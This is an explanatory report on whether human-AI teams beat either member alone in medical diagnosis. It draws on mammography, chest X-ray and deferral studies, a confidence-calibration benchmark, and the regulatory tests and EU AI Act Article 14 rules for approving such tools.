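In the notation used earlier, *a* is the AI's accuracy, *s* is the share of its errors that the person corrects, and 1 − *r* is the share of its correct answers that the person wrongly overrides. The team does at least as well as the AI alone if:

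**1 − *r* ≤ *s* × (1 − *a*) ÷ *a***

The table shows the limit for a person who corrects 30% of the AI's errors.

| AI's accuracy | Errors in 1,000 cases | Errors the person corrects | Wrong overrides the person can afford |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 200 | 60 | 60 of 800 (7.5%) |
| 90% | 100 | 30 | 30 of 900 (3.3%) |
| 99% | 10 | 3 | 3 of 990 (0.3%) |

Experts can far exceed the limit. In the second round of the prostate experiment by Chen and colleagues, the radiologists corrected about 8 of the AI's errors per 100 scans, so the limit was 8 wrong overrides, but they made about 14.

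The table holds *s* at 30% as the AI improves. It could fall, because the remaining errors may be harder to see and people may stop looking for them. It could also rise, if the remaining errors are obvious to a person. But even someone who caught 90% of the errors of a 99% accurate AI would be less accurate than the AI alone if they overrode more than about 0.9% of its correct answers.

The assumption that all errors are equally harmful matters more. If the errors a person corrects are on average *k* times as harmful as those they introduce, the limit is *k* times as high. At 99% accuracy and *k* = 10, a person who corrects 30% of errors could wrongly override up to 3% of correct answers instead of 0.3%. The formula also leaves out the cost of the person's time, which favours automation, and assumes the AI is as accurate in use as it was in the test.

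### Objections to removing the human

That last assumption can fail when patients or equipment change. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, first ran Google's mammography AI on 115,973 stored mammograms from Britain's National Health Service (NHS). Its sensitivity, counting cancers that appeared up to 39 months later, was 54.1%, compared with 43.7% for the first human reader, and its specificity was only slightly lower. They then ran it at 12 London sites without letting it affect care. It would have recalled 11.3% of women at one screening service and 12.3% at the other, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first readers.

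The stored mammograms dated from 2015–16 and the new ones from 2023. Newer equipment may have contributed, since even among the stored mammograms the AI recalled 10.9% of women imaged on one manufacturer's newer machine and 6.3% of those imaged on its older one.

The researchers noticed the excess recalls after about two weeks, and raising the threshold reduced recalls to 6.7% and 10%. The AI still ranked women as well as before, with an AUC of 0.98. Supporters of automation can therefore argue that the trial run worked as it should, but missed cancers are much harder to notice than extra recalls. Only 73 of the 9,266 women had a cancer found at screening, so a service without human readers might not discover a fall in sensitivity until interval cancers appeared. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* estimates that the AUC of mammography AI in a new setting could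 be anywhere from 0.73 to 0.96, and concludes that each programme needs to validate the AI locally.

Another objection is that people have information the test left out, such as what a patient says in the consulting room. The AI could be given that information too, but someone would have to collect it. HealthDay's *Large Language Models Perform Poorly for Differential Diagnosis* (2026) describes a test of 21 language models on 29 written cases. Every model failed more than 80% of the time at listing the possible diagnoses, but less than 40% of the time at giving the final diagnosis, when it had the complete data. Newer models exist and may do better at the start of a case. If they don't, the result supports keeping a clinician to examine the patient and choose what to ask, but it does not show that the clinician should also be able to override the final diagnosis.

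People might also catch the rare errors that do the most harm, which would make *k* large. Some evidence on this comes from Kelly and colleagues, who calculated the effect of replacing the second of two human readers with AI. The two humans had found 40 cancers that the human and the AI would have missed, 35 of them high-risk. But the human and the AI would have found 231 cancers that the two humans had missed, 215 of them high-risk. Replacing a person can therefore cause some severe errors while preventing many more. The calculation still included one human reader, so it does not establish what would happen with none.

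Finally, someone must answer for the decision. The NHS programme requires two human readers, and its software prompts them for a reason for each recall, which the AI does not give. Supporters of automation reply that a hospital or manufacturer can accept liability, and that a signature from someone who cannot tell when the AI is wrong does not protect patients, even if it gives them someone to blame. This reply is convincing about liability but less so about explanation, because a patient or defendant may reasonably want a person who can give reasons and reconsider. However, that person could handle appeals without reviewing every case.

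People who stop doing a task may also become a poor backup if the AI fails. The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* cites a Polish observational study of doctors who regularly used AI during colonoscopies. When they worked without it, their detection rate for precancerous growths was 22.4%, down from 28.4%. Other changes could explain the fall. If the cause was loss of skill, that is an argument against assistance as well as automation, because these doctors had been using the AI as an assistant.

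### Giving the human and the AI separate roles

Rajpurkar and Topol's proposal tries to avoid both automation bias and automation neglect by dividing the work. RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* (2025) sets out three arrangements:

- The AI works first, for example by summarising the patient's records, and the radiologist then interprets the scan.
- The radiologist interprets the scan first, and the AI then drafts the report and suggests follow-up.
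- The AI handles some cases alone, the radiologist handles others alone, and they share the rest.

A hospital could use different arrangements at different times. A trauma centre might have the AI read chest X-rays first overnight, but have doctors read them first when teaching residents. The editorial, quoted in Radiology Business' *Noted scientists urge imaging groups to consider ‘division of labor’*, recommends giving AI and doctors the parts of the work that suit their "unique capabilities".

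Dividing the work does not remove the AI's influence entirely. If the AI leaves a symptom out of its summary, the radiologist may never look for the related disease. Having the AI only draft the report after the radiologist has interpreted the images prevents it from misleading the interpretation, but also from catching a missed cancer. Rajpurkar and Topol present no trial of their framework and call for pilot programmes to test it.

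A Spanish screening study provides evidence on the third arrangement. It automated more of the reading than MASAI, where a radiologist read every mammogram. Allegretto reports in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* that the study included 31,301 women. Under the AI strategy, mammograms that the AI classed as low-risk counted as normal without a radiologist reading them, and two radiologists read the others with AI support. According to the abstract published by France's Institut national du cancer, radiologists' workload fell by 63.6% and detection rose from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women. The recall rate also rose by 14.8%, too much to pass the study's non-inferiority test.

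The extra recalls must have come from the mammograms that radiologists read with AI support, since the AI alone could only clear women. The risk in the automated part is that the AI misses a cancer, and the number of cancers found at screening does not include those that appeared later among the women it had cleared.

An AI and a radiologist can also have different strengths within a single diagnosis. *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* found that radiologists were better at recognising cirrhosis, which is severe scarring of the liver, and a model was better at recognising early scarring. A system that divided cases between them reduced the need for a radiologist's assessment by between 73.7% and 92.0%.

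### Recording the human's opinion first

Having a person answer before seeing the AI's answer keeps the first answer independent and gives the hospital a record of what the AI changed. But the person may then anchor on that first answer. In the "tool to teammate" trial, doctors who answered before seeing GPT-4's analysis scored slightly lower than those who saw it before answering. The prostate radiologists also recorded a diagnosis first in one round, and then rarely switched to the AI's answer when it differed from their own.

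Keeping the AI's and the human's opinions separate may work better where a third person settles disagreements. In *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening*, an AI and a human graded photographs of the retina independently, with arbitration when they differed. This approach needed much less human reading than using two human graders, and was about as accurate in some settings.

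Kelly and colleagues calculated that using the AI as an independent second reader would reduce human readings before arbitration by 46.4% but increase arbitration readings by 60.3%. Total reading time would fall by 32.1%, and detection would rise by at least 17.7%. Detection would rise in practice only if the arbitrators accepted the AI's correct recalls. They could wrongly override the AI, as a single reader could, and no real panel had considered its opinion of these stored mammograms.

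### Showing the AI only when it is confident

The chest radiologists in the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues did worse when the AI's prediction was in the middle of the range, which suggests hiding such predictions. This can work only if the AI is well *calibrated*, meaning that its confidence matches its accuracy. For example, it should be right in 80% of the cases in which it reports 80% confidence.

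Developers can improve calibration through training. *Just how sure are you?* (2026) describes a medical model that gave fewer wrong recommendations on multiple-choice questions when it was better calibrated, because it withheld answers likely to be wrong. In *Calibrated Confidence Expression for Radiology Report Generation* (2026), training reduced a report-writing model's calibration error by more than 80%.

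Withholding uncertain output also removes some correct findings. In the study, keeping only the highest-confidence parts of each radiology report lowered a standard score for the whole report from 0.262 to 0.097. Radiologists might also assume that the AI found nothing when it was only uncertain, so hiding a prediction could cause the kind of omission it was meant to prevent. A reader study would have to test how people respond to missing predictions.

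### CoDoC: a rule for handing cases over

A deferral system decides case by case whether to use the AI's answer or ask a clinician, who then works without the AI. In an early example, *Human–machine partnership with artificial intelligence for chest radiograph diagnosis*, a model handled just over half of the X-rays and passed its low-confidence cases to a group of people. The combination was more accurate than either the radiologists or the AI models alone.

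*Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) introduces a more general system called CoDoC. It needs only a confidence score from the AI, so a hospital could add it to an existing product without changing the product. To train it, the hospital supplies past cases with the AI's score, the clinician's decision and the true diagnosis.

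For each score, CoDoC estimates how often the AI and the clinicians are right about diseased and healthy patients. The hospital chooses how much weight to give sensitivity and specificity, and CoDoC refers cases to clinicians when they do better under that weighting. Suppose that for scores near 0.95 the AI is right in 97% of cases and clinicians in 90%, while for scores near 0.55 the AI is right in 60% and clinicians in 80%. If both kinds of error count equally, CoDoC would accept the AI's answer at 0.95 and refer the case to a clinician at 0.55. Few past cases have exactly the same score, so CoDoC smooths its estimates across similar scores.

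Dvijotham and colleagues tested CoDoC on stored mammograms from 25,856 British women.

| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 64.9% | 93.9% |
| Two radiologists with arbitration | 67.6% | 96.1% |
| CoDoC, set for higher sensitivity | 71.0% | 95.1% |
| CoDoC, set for higher specificity | 68.3% | 96.9% |

The last row shows 31 false alarms per 1,000 healthy women, compared with 39 for the two radiologists, and 0.7 human readings per woman, compared with 2.1. CoDoC therefore achieved complementarity on past data. But the radiologists had read these mammograms as part of a normal workload, and they might perform differently if they saw only the cases that an AI found difficult.

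CoDoC can also compensate for an AI that does worse in a new place. The same mammography AI was clearly less accurate on American women from a population it had not been trained on. After learning from other local cases, CoDoC could raise either sensitivity by 6.9 percentage points or specificity by 3.2 points compared with the single radiologist who usually reads these mammograms, while more than halving the number of human readings.

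Handing cases over is useless when the AI's confidence scores can't identify enough cases that a radiologist would judge better, as results for tuberculosis show. Dvijotham and colleagues used CoDoC with five commercial systems that examine chest X-rays and decide who needs a laboratory test for the disease. All five were more accurate than the radiologists. CoDoC improved on three of them, raising specificity by 1.7 to 5.0 points, but not on the two most accurate. The researchers then tried an almost arbitrarily complicated rule and trained it on the test cases, so it was fitted to the correct answers. Even this rule barely improved on the two best systems, so no rule based on their confidence scores could have done much better.

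### Confident errors in RadLE 2.0

Delegation requires an AI to have low confidence when it is likely to be wrong. RadLE 2.0 (Radiology's Last Exam), a benchmark from the CRASH Lab at Ashoka University in India, tests this in general-purpose and medical models that can interpret images. Each model diagnoses 200 cases and rates its confidence from 0 to 4, or answers "I don't know".

A right answer with high confidence earns full points, a wrong one loses the same number, and "I don't know" scores zero. A confident guess therefore raises the expected score only if it has a better than even chance of being right. Suppose each case is worth up to 10 points and a model answers every case with high confidence, getting 120 right and 80 wrong. It scores 400. If it had answered "I don't know" in 60 of the cases it got wrong, it would have scored 1,000 with the same number of correct diagnoses.

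According to The Decoder, a panel of radiologists scored 988.7 out of 2,000, and the best of 16 models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 758. Google's Gemini 3 Pro made the most correct diagnoses of any model, almost as many as the radiologists, but scored lower than Claude Fable 5. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 was best at identifying which cases to hand over. Several leading models made many wrong diagnoses with high confidence, and the open-weight and specialised medical models tended to answer nearly every case.

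The models' accuracy has improved quickly. *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025) reports that Gemini 3.0 Pro was right in 51% of cases on the first version of the benchmark, compared with 45% for trainees and 83% for board-certified radiologists. The best model two months earlier was right in about 30%. The RadLE 2.0 ranking does not include the newest models, although the CRASH Lab plans to keep adding them. Its results also do not apply directly to a device that looks for a single disease, and such a device may give more reliable confidence scores.

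### Training the AI for the team, and the team for the AI

Developers usually train an AI to be as accurate as possible on its own. In *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!*, Amin, Yin and Khanna (2026) instead train it to improve its user's decisions. They assume that people keep their own answer when they feel confident and, when unsure, follow the AI with a probability that depends on how often it agrees with their confident answers. If it disagrees with 20% of those answers, they follow it in 80% of the cases where they are unsure.

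Training a single AI to do better on cases that people find difficult can make it disagree with them more often where they feel confident, and then they follow its advice less. Amin and colleagues therefore train two models. One learns to imitate people in cases where they are confident, and the other focuses on the cases they find difficult. The system shows the advice of whichever model is more confident.

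They tested it on pictures of everyday objects and dog breeds, which unaided people classified correctly 65.1% of the time.

| Design | AI alone | Simulated team |
|---|---|---|
| One model trained for its own accuracy | 69.9% | 69.1% |
| One model trained for the team | 65.0% | 70.9% |
| Two models | 82.6% | 75.1% |

Amin and colleagues report a gain of up to 9%, but this is a relative figure. Team accuracy rose by 6 percentage points, from 69.1% to 75.1%. The two-model system alone was 7.5 points more accurate than the team, so if the task can be automated, removing the person would give better results. The researchers had also stopped training each model early, at about human accuracy, so that people could still contribute.

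The researchers simulated the teams from people's judgements of 500 of the pictures and their own model of when people follow advice. Because nobody used the system, the study could not test whether agreement makes people trust the AI more in this way. In medicine, an AI that imitates doctors when they are confident could also reassure a doctor who is confident but wrong.

Training users is simpler to propose, but there is little evidence that it works. Telling the prostate radiologists how accurate they and the AI had been did not reduce their wrong overrides to the break-even point. Showing people the right answer after each case may help more, but the studies Berger and colleagues reviewed did not test this experimentally.

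### When each option is better supported

The case for full automation is strongest when the AI alone outperforms its users on recent local cases, makes fewer of the most harmful errors, and gains almost nothing from even the best rule for handing cases to people. The two best tuberculosis systems met the last condition on past data. A service would also need a way to detect missed disease once the human readers were gone, such as having people read a random sample of the cases the AI clears.

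Partial automation is better supported when the AI can identify in advance a large group of cases on which it is reliable, and clinicians are more accurate than the AI on the rest. Confidence scores can identify such a group only if confident errors are rare. Where two people already read every case, using the AI as an independent reader has the added advantage that a human still examines each one.

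The case for having a person make every final decision after seeing the AI's advice is stronger when the person is more accurate than the AI or can check its output against information the AI lacks. For example, the players in the inventory game could see that a shipment had not arrived. Where people have no such check, a redesign of the assistance has to reduce their wrong overrides or increase their corrections enough to reach the break-even point, and only a trial with real users can show that it does.

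## Which comparison an approval should rest on

An approver has to set one rule for every manufacturer before the results are in, whereas a hospital can try several ways of using an AI and keep the one that works best. The rule could compare the AI alone with people, compare the human-AI team with unaided people, or require both tests. It could also compare the team with the best available alternative, which may be the AI alone.

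### The AI alone, or the team against unaided people

Harrison.ai wants standalone studies to be the main evidence for radiology software, even when a radiologist makes the final decision. A manufacturer can run such a test on thousands of stored images and repeat it after every update, and the result does not depend on which readers took part. But standalone results are a poor guide to how well doctors decide with the software's help. In the first GPT-4 trial, the model scored 92% alone and the doctors using it scored 76%. Supporters reply that qualified users will check the output, but a standalone test does not measure whether they do. The case for relying on standalone studies is much stronger where nobody can change the output, as with the eye-screening device.

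The FDA requires detection aids to improve readers' performance, which means comparing the human-AI team with unaided people. Ferrario and colleagues report that Bansal and colleagues made the general case for judging the team's performance in a 2021 paper. When an AI only gives advice and a person remains accountable for the decision, what matters is the quality of that person's decisions.

This argument excludes full automation from the start, which makes the test easy to pass when the AI is very good. If unaided people score 85%, the team 86% and the AI alone 99%, the product passes even though its users gain only 1 of the 14 points by which the AI outperforms them. Defenders can answer that the test guarantees a minimum, since nobody ends up with worse decisions than before, and that the other 13 points are out of reach wherever the law requires a human decision. That is a fair answer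 for the approver, who cannot change the law, but legislators would need the AI's own score to know how much worse the requirement makes decisions.

### Requiring both tests

In practice, the FDA expects detection aids to be tested both alone and with people using them. Having both results helps locate a fault. If the AI scores 70% alone and a team using it scores 80%, the manufacturer should improve the AI. If the AI scores 95% alone but the team still scores 80%, the problem is how people use it.

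Requiring the AI alone to match unaided people as well could exclude useful products. It would have excluded the bird classifier described by Vaccaro and colleagues, which helped people although it was less accurate than they were. Ferrario and colleagues argue that an AI too unreliable to use alone can contribute to a reliable team, for example if people know it is weak and so check its answers more carefully. An approver can avoid this problem by basing the decision about an assistive product on the team's performance, while still requiring manufacturers to measure and publish the AI's own accuracy.

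### The best available alternative, and complementarity as a standard

Vaccaro and colleagues come closest to the fourth position with their higher standard for tasks that can be automated, but they do not propose that standard as a rule for regulators. The case for such a rule is that patients and defendants bear the consequences of errors, so adding a person who makes the decisions less accurate should require justification.

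The rule could, however, keep a useful product off the market. A human-AI team that scores 88.5% would fail because the AI alone scores 90%, and if no hospital is willing to use the AI alone, patients would be left with unaided people, who score 85%. The rule avoids this if it compares the team only with alternatives that someone is willing to offer. The verdict then depends on law, insurance and staffing as well as accuracy, so the approver has to name the alternatives before the test. They might include two readers, or a system that divides cases between people and the AI.

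Complementarity is a stricter requirement because the team must outperform its better member, not just match it. Ferrario and colleagues advise regulators not to make it a condition of compliance. One reason is that nobody can outperform a perfect AI, so a person who always defers to one is part of a reliable process but can never achieve complementarity. Another is that researchers can calculate complementarity only afterwards, from cases whose answers they know, so it does not tell a doctor whether to follow the AI on the current patient.

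Ferrario and colleagues would instead keep complementarity as evidence. They draw on *computational reliabilism*, a theory of knowledge on which a person is justified in accepting a computer's output if the process behind it usually gives adequate results. They apply this to the whole process of a person consulting an AI in a set way. Evidence that this process is reliable includes a record of complementarity, proper validation, error rates for different groups of patients, trained users, and procedures for monitoring and updates.

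They also want the cost of an improvement to count:

**net gain = gain over the better member − λ × cost**

Here λ is the smallest gain an institution would accept for each unit of cost. Suppose a hospital will spend an extra minute per case only if accuracy rises by at least half a percentage point. A team that outperforms its better member by 2 points and takes three extra minutes has a net gain of 0.5 points. If it takes five extra minutes, the net gain is −0.5 points. Ferrario and colleagues give the example of a forensic laboratory that compares recorded voices. The examiner and the software usually agree, so working through a case with the software improves accuracy only slightly, but the examiner must document every extra step and defend it in court.

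The critique is convincing against a pass-or-fail requirement that the team outperform both the human and the AI. It is weaker against the fourth position, which can accept a team that only equals the AI and can also count costs. Computational reliabilism also sets no fixed weights for its many kinds of evidence, so two approvers could read the same file and disagree. They would still need a comparison to base their decision on.

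### When a team result stops applying

A team's score depends on its users, the interface, the workload and the version of the model. For example, if users of the AI that scores 90% wrongly override 5% of its correct answers and correct 30% of its errors, the team scores 88.5%. If an update raises the AI's accuracy to 94% and the users behave as before, the team's score rises to 91.1%. If the new output looks unfamiliar and the users wrongly override 10% of the correct answers but still correct 30% of the errors, the team's score falls to 86.4%. A test of the AI alone would show the same improvement in both cases.

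A new trial for every update would be too expensive, but an approver could specify in advance which changes require one, such as a new interface, new kinds of finding or a large shift in where the AI makes mistakes. The manufacturer could rerun the standalone test after every other update.

A heavy workload can also turn a product labelled as assistance into automation. Suppose that unaided people score 85%, a weaker AI 80% and the team 87%, but that users have time to check only half of the cases and accept the AI's answer on the rest. Accuracy falls to 83.5%, below the 85% that people score unaided. If users did the same with the 90% AI, the team's accuracy would rise from 88.5% to about 89.3%, but half the decisions would be made in a way that nobody had approved. The trial should therefore give people no more time per case than they will have at work, and the hospital should record how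 long they take once the product is in use.

### Which humans to compare with

None of the four positions specifies which human performance should be the standard. The most useful comparator is usually the service people would otherwise get, with its normal number of readers and reference tools. For example, the Danish mammography AI roughly matched one radiologist but found fewer cancers than the programme, which used two.

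Average performance is a reasonable standard if the product will replace or assist a typical professional. Requiring the AI to match the best reader could deny patients an improvement, because the best reader never handles most of their cases. The top score in a study is also partly luck. If twenty readers are all truly 85% accurate and each reads 100 cases, the highest score will typically be about 91%. A hospital with unusually good staff should still compare the product with its own results, since a product that beats the national average could make that hospital's results worse.

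"Unaided" performance becomes harder to define as professionals adopt AI on their own. Suppose that doctors score 85% without any AI, 88% with the chatbots they already use and 88.5% with a new product. The product adds 3.5 points in a trial that bans chatbots but only half a point to current practice. The decision to buy the product should rest on the second figure, though the first is still useful for judging what would happen if the AI failed.

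Comparing a product with current human performance can also make it look better than it is if people have lost skill. In the Polish colonoscopy study, detection without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. A product that brought doctors to 27% would count as augmentation against the later figure, although they had once done better unaided. Comparing the product with the earlier figure as well would show this.

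### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, which include many medical devices and some AI used in courts. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the text as of July 2026. Companies that supply these systems must design them so that people can oversee them effectively, to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of a possible tendency to rely on it automatically or too much, which the Act calls automation bias.

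*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) relates these duties to conditions an overseer must meet, including knowing enough about the situation and having the power to change the outcome. An overseer could meet both conditions and still make the results worse. The radiologists in the prostate experiment could reject the AI's answer, but when they did, they were wrong more often than right.

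Article 14 does not explicitly require anyone to show that people perform better with the AI than without it, or that oversight improves on the AI alone. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that a warning in the manual is still not enough, because effective oversight requires someone to check whether the measures against automation bias work. This is a reasonable reading of "effectively", but no court has had to rule on it because the duty does not yet apply.

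Even on that reading, a provider could comply with the Act and still lower accuracy. Laux and Ruschemeier warn that measures against automation bias may teach people to distrust good output, and that the Act gives providers a reason to err toward distrust. Suppose that training leads users of the 90%-accurate AI to correct 40% of its errors instead of 30%, but also to override 7% of its correct answers instead of 5%. Their automation bias decreases, but the team's accuracy falls from 88.5% to 87.7%.

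The Act explicitly requires providers to make awareness of automation bias possible, but hospitals and courts control workload and working conditions, which also affect the bias. The Act does require these users to assign oversight to competent, trained people with enough authority and support. Proving a failure would be hard, because it is rarely clear from a single mistaken decision that automation bias caused it. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on experts, who could look for suspiciously quick decisions in the system's records.

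*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes two extremes in how authorities could test oversight. An auditor with a checklist could confirm that staff had received training and that a stop button existed. Researchers could instead watch people oversee the system and measure whether they noticed errors and overrode them correctly. The checklist is cheap but might approve oversight that does not work, while the experiment needs specialists and its results may not apply in other settings. Langer and colleagues suggest combining them, for example by running an experiment when the checklist gives an unclear result. For the products that matter most, a reader study run under normal working conditions could provide both the evidence for approval and the evidence about oversight.

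The European standard that could settle some of this is unfinished. The draft of its part on human oversight is open for comment until 7 October 2026, according to the German standards body DIN's listing, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026).

The delay in writing standards was one reason why legislators postponed the rules. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) sets two dates for Article 14:

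| Type of high-risk system | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as employment and the administration of justice | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Products under the safety laws in Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Systems on the market by the relevant date come under the rules only if their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The Commission may also limit particular duties where product-safety law protects people equally well. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* notes that legislators also softened a separate duty, so companies need only support the development of AI literacy among their staff and no longer have to ensure a sufficient level of it.

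### The 88.5% team and its 90% AI

In the worked example, unaided people score 85%, the AI 90% and the team 88.5%. The four positions lead to these verdicts:

| Position | Comparison | Use as assistance | Use without a human decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 90% against 85% | Approve, without evidence about users | Approve |
| Team against unaided people | 88.5% against 85% | Approve | No verdict |
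| Both tests | Both of the above | Approve | No verdict, though the AI passes its part |
| Best alternative, automation available | 88.5% against 90% | Reject | Approve, since 90% is the best result |
| Best alternative, automation unavailable | 88.5% against 85% | Approve | Not available |

Under the first position, the product would still qualify for approval as assistance if the team had scored 80%, below unaided people. That is reason enough not to use that position for products that advise a person. The second and third positions lead to a sound decision on assistance here, but only the fourth requires checking whether the product would do better without its users. None of the four can justify approving a system that decides the easy cases and passes the rest to people, because nobody has tested that arrangement.

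A different human baseline could reverse some of the verdicts. If the current service uses two readers who together score 89%, the human-AI team fails and the AI alone passes.

The fourth position could also favour assistance if some errors are more harmful than others. The users introduce 45 errors for every 30 they correct, so the team does less harm than the AI alone if the corrected errors are on average more than 1.5 times as harmful as the new ones.

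The size of the test matters too. If the figures come from a single test of 1,000 cases, the AI's lead of 1.5 points over the human-AI team has a 95% confidence interval of about −0.2 to 3.2 points. An approver who required proof that the team was at most one point worse than the AI would reject the team, but one who required proof that the AI was better before removing the human would keep the human. With the same results in 4,000 cases, the interval would narrow to about 0.7 to 2.3 points, which would meet the requirement for removing the human.
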